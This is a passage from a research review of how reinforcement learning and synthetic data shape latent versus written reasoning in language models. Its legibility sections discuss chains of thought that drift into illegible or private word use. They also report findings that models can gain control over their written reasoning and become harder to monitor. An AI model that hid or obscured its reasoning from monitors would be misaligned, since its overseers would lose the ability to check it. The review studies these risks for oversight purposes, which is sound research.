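| Written reasoning | 29.9% | 37.5% | 5,466 steps |
| Latent mixtures | 27.0% | 41.7% | 1,649 steps |

The latent version began with a lower score than the written version but ended with a higher one, gaining nearly twice as much from reward. It scored higher on all three mathematics sets and slightly lower on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its answers also stayed varied. With 64 tries and added noise, it solved 50.0% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 23.3% for the written version.

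The written version may be a weak baseline, however. It solved 16.6% of the 2024 AIME problems on one try, whereas DeepSeek had reached 22.3% by applying RL to an older maths model of the same size. In a companion experiment with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, ordinary RL collapsed partway through training, which also suggests that better settings might have helped. The two methods scored almost the same there, at 58.3% for latent steps and 58.0% for written ones, though the latent chains were less than a quarter as long.

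The method also needed several repairs before it worked. Applying ordinary GRPO to the latent model consistently made training collapse, and *Latent-GRPO* traces part of the trouble to the direction of the updates. In an earlier method, the change to a token's share of the mixture is proportional to

A × (1 − e^−Δ)

where Δ is the amount by which noise raised or lowered that token's score. If the noise lowered it by 0.5, the bracket is about −0.65, so a right answer makes the token less probable even though it was part of the mixture that succeeded. *Latent-GRPO* shifts the noise so that Δ is always positive. Without this change, accuracy fell sharply and training eventually collapsed.

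The other main problem is that rewarding latent steps can average different solutions together. One right solution to 24 × 17 might begin by splitting 17 into 10 and 7, and another by splitting 24 into 20 and 4. A model that writes its steps can make both openings more probable and still choose one each time. A latent model has a single vector for its first step, and rewarding both solutions pulls that vector towards a point between them that may not lead to either calculation. *Latent-GRPO* therefore lets only one right attempt per question adjust the first latent step. Later steps don't need this rule because the attempts have already diverged. Having to commit to a token is useful here because it keeps different solutions apart, although defenders of latent reasoning count it as a loss of information.

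Reward alone also failed to turn a model that writes out its reasoning steps into one that reasons in latent steps. *Latent-GRPO* concludes that supervised training must supply the latent format before RL can improve it. Text therefore keeps its starting advantage, but a developer who has done the conversion may then get more from each round of RL.

*SofT-GRPO* (2025) claims in its subtitle that soft thinking can surpass RL on ordinary tokens. When *Latent-GRPO* tested that method on its own latent models, the average score rose by only 0.3 points for the model with 1 billion weights and fell by 2.6 for the one with 7 billion. The two findings may be compatible, because *SofT-GRPO* started from models such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to reason at length in writing.

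### Rewarding raw hidden vectors

Other researchers have tried to apply RL to chains of raw vectors like Coconut's. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls existing latent models "imitation-bound" because they mostly learn to copy compressed written solutions. Its method gets randomness from dropout, which switches off a random tenth of the network's internal signals. The method runs each latent step four times with different signals switched off, fits a Gaussian to the results, and uses it to estimate how probable the vector in a given attempt was. It also trains the model to decide when to stop, so the model can take more steps on harder problems.

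They applied this to already trained Coconut and CODI models built on GPT-2 and a Llama model with 1 billion weights. Both base models had learned from text, and the training for both latent methods had also used written solutions. The best model's average accuracy on three school arithmetic tests rose from 54.6% to 55.0%, still below the 56.3% of a model trained on written steps without RL. Gains were larger with several tries per problem, and accuracy within 8 and 16 tries improved in all 12 combinations of model and test. The method evidently works, but the results are little evidence of how latent RL compares with written RL, because the models trained on written steps had no RL.

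In *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a text-pretrained model, to write one marker to begin a block of latent steps and another to return to text. The markers are ordinary tokens, so RL can adjust when the model uses latent steps without assigning probabilities to vectors. RL can't directly adjust what the latent steps contain, which depends mostly on earlier training with written solutions.

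RL reduced the share of problems on which this model used latent reasoning from 81% to 58%, even though the reward included a bonus for right answers that used latent steps. Accuracy on the problems where it still used latent steps rose from 66.7% to 79.3%, but the model may have kept latent steps for problems that suited it. The paper's main comparison lists 79.3% as the model's score on all of MATH-500, while an appendix lists 72.6% for the default setting. Both figures are below the 80.6% scored by a version trained only to imitate written solutions. The model still wrote more than 1,600 tokens per problem on average.

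Yang and colleagues then changed the latent vectors on problems where the model had used them and answered correctly. Replacing the vectors with zeros lowered accuracy from 100% to 33%, which they take as evidence that the vectors help in ways specific to each problem. But replacing them with random vectors of the same length lowered accuracy by only 9.5 points, compared with 19 points for skipping the latent step. Most of the benefit doesn't seem to depend on what the vectors contain. The zeros may have lowered accuracy so much because they were unlike any input the model had received before.

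*The Weight of Silence* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a chess model. Its researchers trained the model in stages to replace written reasoning with latent thoughts, then applied RL. When they intervened on the latent thoughts before and after RL, they found that the model did not rely on the thoughts' specific content at either point. RL mainly improved the weights rather than the latent computation. A reward can therefore raise a latent model's score without improving its latent reasoning, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether that reasoning improved.

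### How the methods compare

The table gives single-attempt scores for one model from each study. The models have between 1 and 8 billion weights, and all were first pretrained on text.

| Method | Test | Trained with latent steps and reward | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butt and colleagues, soft tokens | MATH-500 | 44.5%, writing normally at test time | 49.1%, with RL |
| Yue, Jin and colleagues, token plus mixture | five science and maths sets | 70.0% | 69.1%, with RL |
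| *Latent-GRPO*, mixture | four hard sets | 41.7% | 37.5%, with RL |
| You and colleagues, raw vectors | three arithmetic sets | 55.0% | 56.3%, without RL |
| Yang and colleagues, raw vectors between markers | MATH-500 | 72.6% in the default setting | 80.6%, without RL |

The scores can't be used to rank the methods, because the models and tests differ. But the methods that build their vectors from the model's next-word predictions match or beat written reasoning in two of three cases, while those that feed back raw vectors fall short of it, even though the written-reasoning models had no RL. So the latent methods that gain most from reward are also the ones that draw most directly on pretraining. All of these experiments use models with at most 8 billion weights and far less RL than frontier developers now use.

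### Looped models and the reward for each pass

A looped model avoids these difficulties with probabilities because it samples a token after its last pass. The question is how well a reward for the tokens can improve the passes before them. Ouro's developers found that RL added little to the gains from supervised training in their looped models with four passes.

Williams and Tureci (2026), in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, attribute this to the way GRPO uses only the prediction from the last pass. Each pass produces a vector that the model could turn into a prediction, so they replaced the last pass's term in the policy gradient with a weighted sum over all of them:

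Σₖ wₖ log pₖ(token), where the weights wₖ add up to 1

If an attempt succeeds, the new method makes its tokens more probable after every pass. It raised the average score on five sets of maths problems from 38.8% to 51.2% in the larger Ouro model, which has 2.6 billion weights and had already learned to write out long reasoning. GRPO raised the same model's average to 42.5%. The new method also shortened the written solutions, although the reward did not favour brevity. Since the tests allowed at most 3,072 tokens per answer, part of the gain may have come from finishing within that limit.

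Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoopRPT*, took the reward from text instead of from a check on the final answer. They used competition problems with written solutions and concentrated on the tokens that were hardest to predict. The reward for stopping after pass k is

R(k) = log pₖ(next token) − b − λ(k − k₀)

Here b is how well a slowly changing copy of the model predicts the same token, k₀ is the number of passes that copy would use, and λ sets the penalty for an extra pass. Noise in the hidden vectors lets the model try different stopping points. This version of RL uses human-written solutions to give latent steps a target at every hard token, which they lack when the reward depends only on the answer.

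The same 2.6-billion-weight Ouro design, this time starting from its base model, improved from 81.8% to 85.4% on grade-school problems. It also needed fewer passes, 2.3 on average instead of 3.5 for the hardest tokens. Without written steps, its score on those problems rose by 26 points. The smaller model, with 1.4 billion weights, went from 20.6% to 37.0% on MATH-500, but continued next-token training on the same text produced about half of that gain.

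Tang and colleagues found that ordinary GRPO made both models much worse, cutting the smaller one's score on grade-school problems from 78% to 4%. Williams and Tureci saw modest gains from GRPO on the same architecture, so looping itself can't be the cause of the drop. The difference most likely comes from the starting point, since their models had already trained on written reasoning.

Reward can therefore strengthen written and hidden steps at the same time in looped models. The 26-point gain is another example of training on text improving what a model can do without writing.

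### Whether the words stay readable

A reward for right answers also doesn't depend on how the steps read. If a clear sentence and a cryptic abbreviation lead to right answers equally often, RL doesn't favour the sentence. Models keep using ordinary language at first because pretraining made it overwhelmingly probable, and because developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its behaviour before RL. But if shorthand appears more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, training will make it more common.

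DeepSeek-R1-Zero was an early example of such a change. It mixed English and Chinese within a single solution, and DeepSeek described its reasoning as hard to read. DeepSeek trained the model's successor, DeepSeek-R1, with an added reward for the share of words in the intended language, which kept the language consistent but slightly lowered performance. The hybrid models of Yue, Jin and colleagues also switched between English and Chinese in some solutions. Mixing languages is a mild problem for oversight, because a bilingual person can still read the reasoning and a program can translate it.

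OpenAI's o3 departed further from ordinary usage. Excerpts of its reasoning published in 2025 repeat words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "illusions" where their usual meanings make little sense. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose found that many models trained with RL, though not the Claude models, write passages that neither people nor other models can follow, and then give readable answers. Accuracy fell by about half when a model could use only the legible parts of its reasoning, which suggests that the illegible parts helped the model reach its answers. But when Jose sampled many solutions to the same question, the less legible ones were no more likely to be right. Some of the strangeness may therefore be a harmless by-product of training rather than a more efficient language.

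RL can also make reasoning easier to monitor. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models, with 1.5 and 4 billion weights, that had already learned to reason at length. They rewarded only right answers and correct format. To measure monitorability, they mostly added hints to questions and had another model judge from the reasoning whether the hint had influenced the answer. The score is the share of influenced answers that this monitor catches, multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it clears.

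Most of the improvement came early, and it depended on the training data:

| Training data | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

These are averages over both models. Some combinations got worse, and training the larger model on science made its reasoning on code harder to monitor. Monitorability did not reliably improve when performance did. The researchers link the gains mainly to more predictable reasoning and closer attention to the question, and found no sign that the answers had come to depend more on the written steps. Allowing longer solutions during training raised performance but seemed to limit monitorability, which is a concern for developers who train on very long tasks.

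This is good evidence that reward doesn't have to damage written reasoning, but it doesn't contradict the reports of illegible text. A model can mention a hint clearly and still write other passages strangely, and 800 steps on small models may be too few for much drift, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400. Instruction-following data may also have a drawback, because a model that gets better at following instructions might also get better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI's November 2026 study, which found that RL can increase that control, and AISI's December results both suggest that frontier models have become harder to monitor, though neither attributes the decline to RL alone.

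### What pretraining guards against

RL can leave a model's reasoning in one of three conditions, and they differ in how much has to change for a model to get there:

| Form of reasoning | What has to change | Effect of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Readable text | nothing | gives the model this form to start with |
| Tokens used in ways people don't use them | only the probabilities of tokens the model can already write | slows the change but doesn't prevent it |
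| Latent vectors | the input to each step, and usually a stage of supervised training | makes the first attempts poor, so RL has little to reward |

The advantage from pretraining on text is the strongest barrier to latent chains of raw vectors. Yue, Jin and colleagues' model earned no reward when it tried such chains without preparation, and every successful method used written solutions, token mixtures or both. Mixtures lower the barrier because they let a model move away from single tokens while still using what it learned from text. They may also stay partly readable, since an observer can look up which tokens went into each mixture.

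Pretraining protects much less against a model using words in a private way. A model can drift into this through many small changes, none of which lowers its success rate, without any change to its architecture. Reward provides at most one bit of information per attempt, so a model could hardly learn a whole new language from scratch this way, but reward can easily make odd usages more common if the model already produces them occasionally.

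Even if frontier models keep reasoning in tokens, people may therefore understand less of that reasoning than expected. To keep the tokens readable, a developer may have to reward readability separately, as DeepSeek did, and accept some loss of performance.

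## What synthetic text does to the advantage

Models now write much of the text that new models learn from. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes in unusual detail how developers make this synthetic text. Four of the models trained on a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of which came from other models. As that share grows, less of a new model's reasoning comes directly from human writers. But the case for written reasoning depends only on a large supply of reasoning in words, whoever wrote them, so synthetic text could strengthen or weaken it.

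### Four kinds of synthetic text

The table gives an invented example of each of the four main kinds, which overlap in practice. Two examples reuse the story of Anna's train, in which the author never mentions that the train arrives at 10:15.

| Kind | What a model might write |
|---|---|
| Rewritten human text | Anna's train left at 9:40 and took 35 minutes. That gave her a quarter of an hour before the 10:30 meeting. |
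| New problem with a solution | A bus leaves at 14:05 and takes 50 minutes. How long is the wait for a film at 15:15? Answer: 20 minutes. |
| Reasoning trace from a stronger model | (The same problem.) The bus gets in at 14:55. From 14:55 to 15:15 is 20 minutes. Wait, let me check the first sum. 5 plus 50 is 55, so yes. |
| Document with added reasoning | Anna caught the 9:40 train, which takes 35 minutes. *So it gets in at 10:15.* The meeting was at 10:30, so she had 15 minutes to spare. |

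A model can rewrite human text by rephrasing a web page, translating it or turning it into questions and answers. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model with 400 billion weights. Its developers generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for a training mixture of 20 trillion. About 6.5 trillion of the synthetic tokens were rephrased web text, which may therefore make up as much as a third of the mixture. Developers usually check rewritten text with an automatic quality rating. K2-Horizon's developers, for example, trained the models partly on NVIDIA's collections of rephrased pages and left out everything rated below medium-high.

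A model that writes one programming exercise after another soon repeats itself, so generated problems need a source of variety. The K2-Horizon developers gave a model a programming concept, a snippet of real code and a random set of requirements, such as the difficulty and the field of application. This produced 259 million tasks. They had a model solve them but never ran the solutions. This material makes up about 12% of the mixture they planned from. For a much smaller set of writing tasks with rules such as a word limit, a program checked every answer and discarded those that broke a rule.

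To make reasoning traces, developers give a stronger model a problem and keep its full written working as well as its answer. Two models wrote about 1.2 trillion tokens of traces for the K2-Horizon mathematics problems. These traces and those for code and other tasks make up nearly 17% of the corpus. The developers removed only defects that spoil many tokens at once, such as unfinished or looping text, and did not check the mathematics answers against reference answers.

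A model can add reasoning to a finished document by filling in thinking that the author left out. The K2-Horizon developers started from about 21 million sets of code changes that programmers had made on GitHub. A model read the discussion, the files and the edits, and wrote what the programmer might have been thinking before each edit. The code is real, so each thought has to lead to something a person did, but nobody can check whether the person thought it. This produced 181 billion tokens for mid-training. That stage used about 1.9 trillion tokens, so a single pass through this data would make up roughly a tenth of it.

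### Writing down the steps that people skip

All four kinds are text, so a model can train on them as usual, with a target at every token. Added reasoning also supplies targets for steps that the human author skipped, which is the clearest way synthetic text can enlarge the advantage. Ruan and colleagues had already shown this on a small scale by inferring the thoughts behind mathematical web pages.

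In *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a model read each document and write out an expert's thoughts about it, which they added after the document. They tried this with 100 billion tokens. In one of their examples, the token 890 is the answer to a polynomial division problem. Suppose the problem asks for the largest whole number n for which n + 10 divides n³ + 100. The division leaves a remainder of −900, so n + 10 must divide 900, and n is at most 890. A model has little chance of predicting 890 from the question alone unless it has memorised the answer. The added thoughts derive the number in steps that the model can learn to predict.

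Wang, Yang and colleagues trained two models with 8 billion weights from scratch on the same number of tokens, one on documents alone and the other on documents with added thoughts. The second model trained on only about a third as many documents, because the thoughts took up the rest of its tokens. It solved 50.1% of grade-school math problems and 21.8% of the competition problems in MATH, compared with 19.2% and 9.1% for the first model. Its average over five tests came within three points of that of Llama-3.1-8B, which had trained on 150 times as many tokens.

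They also tested what happens when human text runs short, by limiting both models to 10 billion tokens of human documents and 40 billion training tokens in total. The ordinary model was trained on its documents four times and soon stopped improving much. The other model was trained once on longer versions of the documents, with thoughts added, and continued to improve.

The model that wrote the thoughts had learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, so some of the gain came from a better reasoner. But that can't explain all of it. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights, trained on the added thoughts and then on other R1 traces, beat the model that wrote the thoughts on nine of ten tests, even though the latter had trained on more traces. Wang, Yang and colleagues suggest that explaining a text is often easier than producing it from scratch, so a model can explain answers it could not have found.

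Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, put the thoughts between passages of the original text. They continued the pretraining of Llama-3-8B in several ways, then applied the same RL on mathematics problems to each version. These are the average scores on four mathematics tests and one science test:

| Training before the final RL | Score after it |
|---|---|
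| none | 12.0% |
| 10.5 billion tokens of ordinary documents | 16.5% |
| 10.5 billion tokens of documents with added thoughts | 34.8% |
| the same, then RL on continuing documents | 38.4% |

In the extra stage listed in the last row, the model reads the start of a document, writes a thought and then predicts the text that follows. Another model rewards the prediction if it is close enough to what the author wrote. Because the human text is the reference answer, developers can reward reasoning on subjects where no program can check an answer.

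The benefit depends on what the model has already been trained on. Qwen3-8B, which started out much stronger than Llama, got worse when trained on documents with added thoughts. Its score on grade-school problems fell from 90.7% to 63.9%, and a short stage of RL on continuing documents raised it only to 89.1%. Training on ordinary documents also made it worse. Qwen had probably already learned most of what it could from the added thoughts, so developers shouldn't expect gains like Llama's from a model already trained on a lot of reasoning.

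### Copying a stronger model's traces

Distillation, in which a weaker model learns from a stronger one's outputs, lets a developer keep only good examples. DeepSeek sampled several solutions to each problem from a version of its R1 model, kept the correct ones, and dropped those that mixed languages or were hard to read. This left about 600,000 reasoning traces, to which DeepSeek added 200,000 other examples. Training on these examples, without any RL, put a 32-billion-weight base model far ahead of a copy trained only with a long run of RL.

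Wang, Yang and colleagues used a smaller public collection of 350,000 examples from R1. The table shows scores on the 2024 AIME, with the makers' own tuned versions for comparison.

| Model | Makers' version | Trained on R1's traces | Trained on documents with added thoughts, then on R1's traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 3.1% | 20.8% | 28.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.8% | 5.8% | 18.6% |
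| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.1% | 50.5% | 57.5% |

The traces alone did little for Llama, probably because its pretraining text contained less reasoning than Qwen's. Like RL, distillation seems to work best on a base model pretrained on a lot of reasoning, and adding more text of that kind can make up for too little of it in pretraining.

Developers disagree about how much the filtering matters. *K2-Horizon* argues that every token is a separate target, so a trace that includes "2 + 2 = 5" has one wrong target and perhaps thousands of right ones. Discarding the whole trace wastes good material and makes the collection less varied. Gandhi and colleagues' experiment supports this, since solutions with wrong answers taught useful habits just as well as correct solutions did. But a stage of RL came right afterward and could correct mistakes. The K2-Horizon developers also gave successful traces more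 weight, training on all the traces of agents at work but repeating the successful ones at the end.

### Where the advantage could shrink

If models can write the reasoning, a developer depends less on people for it, but still needs human writing. The models themselves learned from human text, and the better methods still start from human documents or code. *K2-Horizon* describes one such method, in which a model answers millions of questions from web pages that a search engine retrieves. The answers are new text, written in forms such as a legal memorandum or an argument from first principles, but most of their facts come from the pages.

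Experiments on the best mixture give no simple rule. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) tried different amounts of synthetic text in training runs of about a trillion tokens. The best share rose with model size, from around 12.5% at 3 billion weights to 25% at 6 billion. The K2-Horizon developers found almost the opposite for instruction-style examples. In models with 1.5 billion weights, a mixture heavy in these examples averaged 40.5% on 13 tests, compared with 36.6% for one heavy in web text. Extrapolating from small runs, they predicted that the web-heavy mixture would do better at 31 billion weights, by 57.4% to 55.1%. Their web text included pages that models had rewritten, so the prediction is better evidence for the value of broad subject coverage than of human authorship. The prediction is also for a model about twenty times larger than any used to make it.

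Synthetic reasoning could also move away from how people write. The K2-Horizon developers found that model reasoning lacks variety and often seems unnatural, and had another model turn many of the traces into study guides and dialogues. Their task-writing model ended 73% of its programming exercises with "Good luck!", which they removed. They missed a more harmful pattern in their examples of coding agents, all of which used the same name for the project folder. The trained model kept looking for that folder when the project was elsewhere, and its pass rate fell by 40% when the task did not give the location.

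These habits are harmless to a human reader, but the process that spreads them could also spread private uses of words. If RL teaches one model to use "overshadow" in a strange sense, and its reasoning traces enter the next model's pretraining data, the next model will learn that sense as ordinary language. Pretraining would then no longer pull the model back towards normal usage. Developers can reduce the risk by filtering for readability, as DeepSeek did. OpenAI found that model-generated data can also increase a model's control over its written reasoning. This is a separate concern, because a readable trace can still leave something out.

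The same method that produces written reasoning steps on a huge scale can also produce text that trains models to skip them. The K2-Horizon developers made a version of their programming data with only the task and the final answer. At 790 billion tokens, it is slightly larger than the main set, which includes the reasoning. To predict an answer without written steps, a model has to do more of the computation in its hidden layers.

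A developer can also reuse written traces to train a latent model. CODI and SIM-CoT already take their targets from written solutions, and synthetic traces make such solutions easy to produce. *LaTER* (2026) used a stronger model to condense traces into a short "intuition" and a compressed solution. The length of the intuition determined how many latent steps the trained model took before it began to write. The training set had 69,745 examples, far fewer than the 250 million mathematics problems in *K2-Horizon*. More traces directly help models reason in writing, but they also make it easier to train models that reason in latent steps instead.

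### A corpus of hidden vectors

*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* points out that synthetic data has so far been in natural language as well. A developer could try to create a latent equivalent by saving a model's hidden vectors while it solves problems and training later models to predict them. One obstacle is storage, because a vector of 4,000 numbers takes about 8,000 bytes, while a token takes a little over two. Storing one vector for each of 10 trillion tokens would take 80 petabytes, compared with about 22 terabytes for the tokens. Even if each latent step replaced ten tokens, the vectors would take 8 petabytes.

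*ReGuLaR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest attempt so far. It cuts each written solution into segments, renders each segment as an image, and passes the image through an encoder that another team built for reading documents. A small trained adapter converts the encoder's output vector to the form the language model uses, and training pulls the matching latent step towards the result. Because the encoder never changes, a developer could compute its vectors once and store them. But each vector is a compressed copy of existing text, so the stored vectors would contain no reasoning that the text lacked.

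Other methods compute their targets during training. *KaVa* (2025) has the same model read a written solution, compresses the internal record this leaves, and trains the latent steps to match the compressed version. *LanteRn* (2026) notes that human annotators can't supply vectors as training targets, so it takes them from the model's own image encoder, at the parts of a picture that a written explanation refers to. These targets can add visual detail that the explanation doesn't mention, but only for questions about images.

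Models can also learn to predict vectors made from ordinary documents. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) compresses each short run of tokens into one vector and trains a model to predict the next one. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 8.9 billion weights that predicts both the next token and the next "concept", which is the average of its own hidden vectors over a few tokens. The model trained on 5.73 trillion tokens and came close to the loss of an ordinary model of the same size with 85% of the computation, so predicting vectors can work at a substantial scale. But the concepts change as the model learns, so they can't be stored beforehand, and they summarise what an author wrote, including any gaps the author left.

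A latent corpus that went beyond text would have to come from a model that already reasoned well in vectors. A developer could save that model's successful latent chains, as DeepSeek saved R1's correct traces. But a vector has meaning only within the model that produced it, whereas R1's traces could train both Qwen and Llama models because they all process text. According to *Beyond tokens* (2026), two copies of one model share the same latent space, separately tuned versions have similar but not identical ones, and models with different architectures need a learned converter.

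*Portable Semantics, Private Dialects* (Marincat, 2026) tested whether such vectors still work when moved between separately trained groups of models. Six groups, each with four copies of a small Qwen model, learned to pass along a number from 0 to 16. Each copy applied an operation to the number and passed on the result as a pair of vectors. Marincat then inserted one group's vectors into another. The vectors transferred perfectly between two groups whose new parts had started from the same random values. All 26 tests between groups with different starting values failed, although every group used the same underlying language model. Fitting a conversion between the groups' vectors didn't fix this. The best type of conversion averaged 36% accuracy on numbers it had not been fitted to, where guessing would give 6%. The task is tiny, so larger models might be more compatible.

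There is some evidence that one model can use another's internal vectors. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) trained converters between Qwen3 models so that one could use vectors stored by another. On the kinds of task used in training, this gave better answers than passing text between the models when both had seen the same input. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, found that a simple linear conversion sometimes lets one model's output layer turn another's vectors into fluent text. It worked only for the last one or two layers, where models prepare to choose a word, and Gorbett and Jana don't regard it as evidence of shared reasoning. A company could perhaps maintain a corpus of internal vectors for one family of models and retrain the converters with each release. A text corpus doesn't need this maintenance, and developers can share it.

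### Learning with little or no human reasoning

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) is the best-known case of a system that reached a very high level with no human examples. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, by playing against itself. In each position, a neural network gave every move a probability and estimated who would win. A search then used these estimates to explore several hundred continuations, which usually led to a better choice of move than the network's first guess. Training adjusted the network to reduce

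L = (z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the result of the game and v the network's forecast of it, p(a) is the probability the network gave to move a, and π(a) is the share of the search that went to that move. The second term has the same form as the pretraining loss, with the preferences of the search in place of the next word. AlphaZero therefore had a target at every step, as a model trained on written solutions does, but it produced those targets itself.

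AlphaZero shows that human examples are not essential for strong play, or even for good training targets at each step. It depended on exact rules that a computer could simulate millions of times, a clear result at the end of every match, and separate networks for chess, shogi and Go. Formal mathematics comes fairly close to these conditions because a program can check every step of a proof. Most questions that people ask in words do not, since no simulator can check whether another sentence improves an argument about history.

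Absolute Zero (2025), by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, applies self-play to a language model. The model invents small programming puzzles and tries to solve them, and a computer checks the answers by running the code. The model might have to predict a program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits some examples. The reward for inventing a puzzle is 1 − s, where s is the model's success rate at solving it, or zero if the model never solves it. A puzzle it solves a quarter of the time earns 0.75, while one it always solves earns zero, so the reward favors puzzles that are hard but possible.

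The self-play training used no human-written problems or solutions, and it improved the models' mathematics as well as their programming. The "zero" refers only to this stage, because the Qwen2.5 models it started from had already learned language, code and mathematics from a huge body of text. The average gain was 5.7 points for the version with 3 billion weights, 10.2 for the one with 7 billion and 13.2 for the one with 14 billion, so self-play did more for models that started out more capable. Absolute Zero is good evidence that a developer can do without human exercises late in training, but it did not test a model that had never read any reasoning.

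Small puzzle solvers come closer to learning latent reasoning from scratch. *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?* (Ge and Liao, 2026) reviews the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million weights, and its successor, the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million. Neither was pretrained on text. Each learned a type of puzzle from about a thousand examples and solves it by running the same small network over a hidden state many times. The Tiny Recursive Model scored about 87% on a set of extremely hard Sudoku puzzles that language models writing out their reasoning had failed completely. HRM scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles meant to test general reasoning, compared with 34.5% for o3-mini.

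Latent steps are easier to train here because a half-finished solution has the same form as a finished one. After each round of computation, the model fills in the whole Sudoku grid, and training compares that grid with the correct solution, so every round has a target and nobody has to write out the intermediate steps. HRM is named for its two modules, one fast and one slow, but in later tests a plain repeated network did about as well on Sudoku. Ge and Liao conclude that most of HRM's performance comes from repeated refinement with frequent targets.

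These results refute any claim that latent reasoning has to begin with human text. They are weaker evidence about general reasoning, even on ARC-AGI-1, because the solvers also train on the worked examples that come with the test puzzles and can't be used on a new puzzle without further training. A Sudoku has one correct grid, whereas an essay or a plan has many acceptable versions and no fixed layout to refine. Ge and Liao leave open whether the method can handle language, and HRM-Text, a looped model that can, learned language from text.
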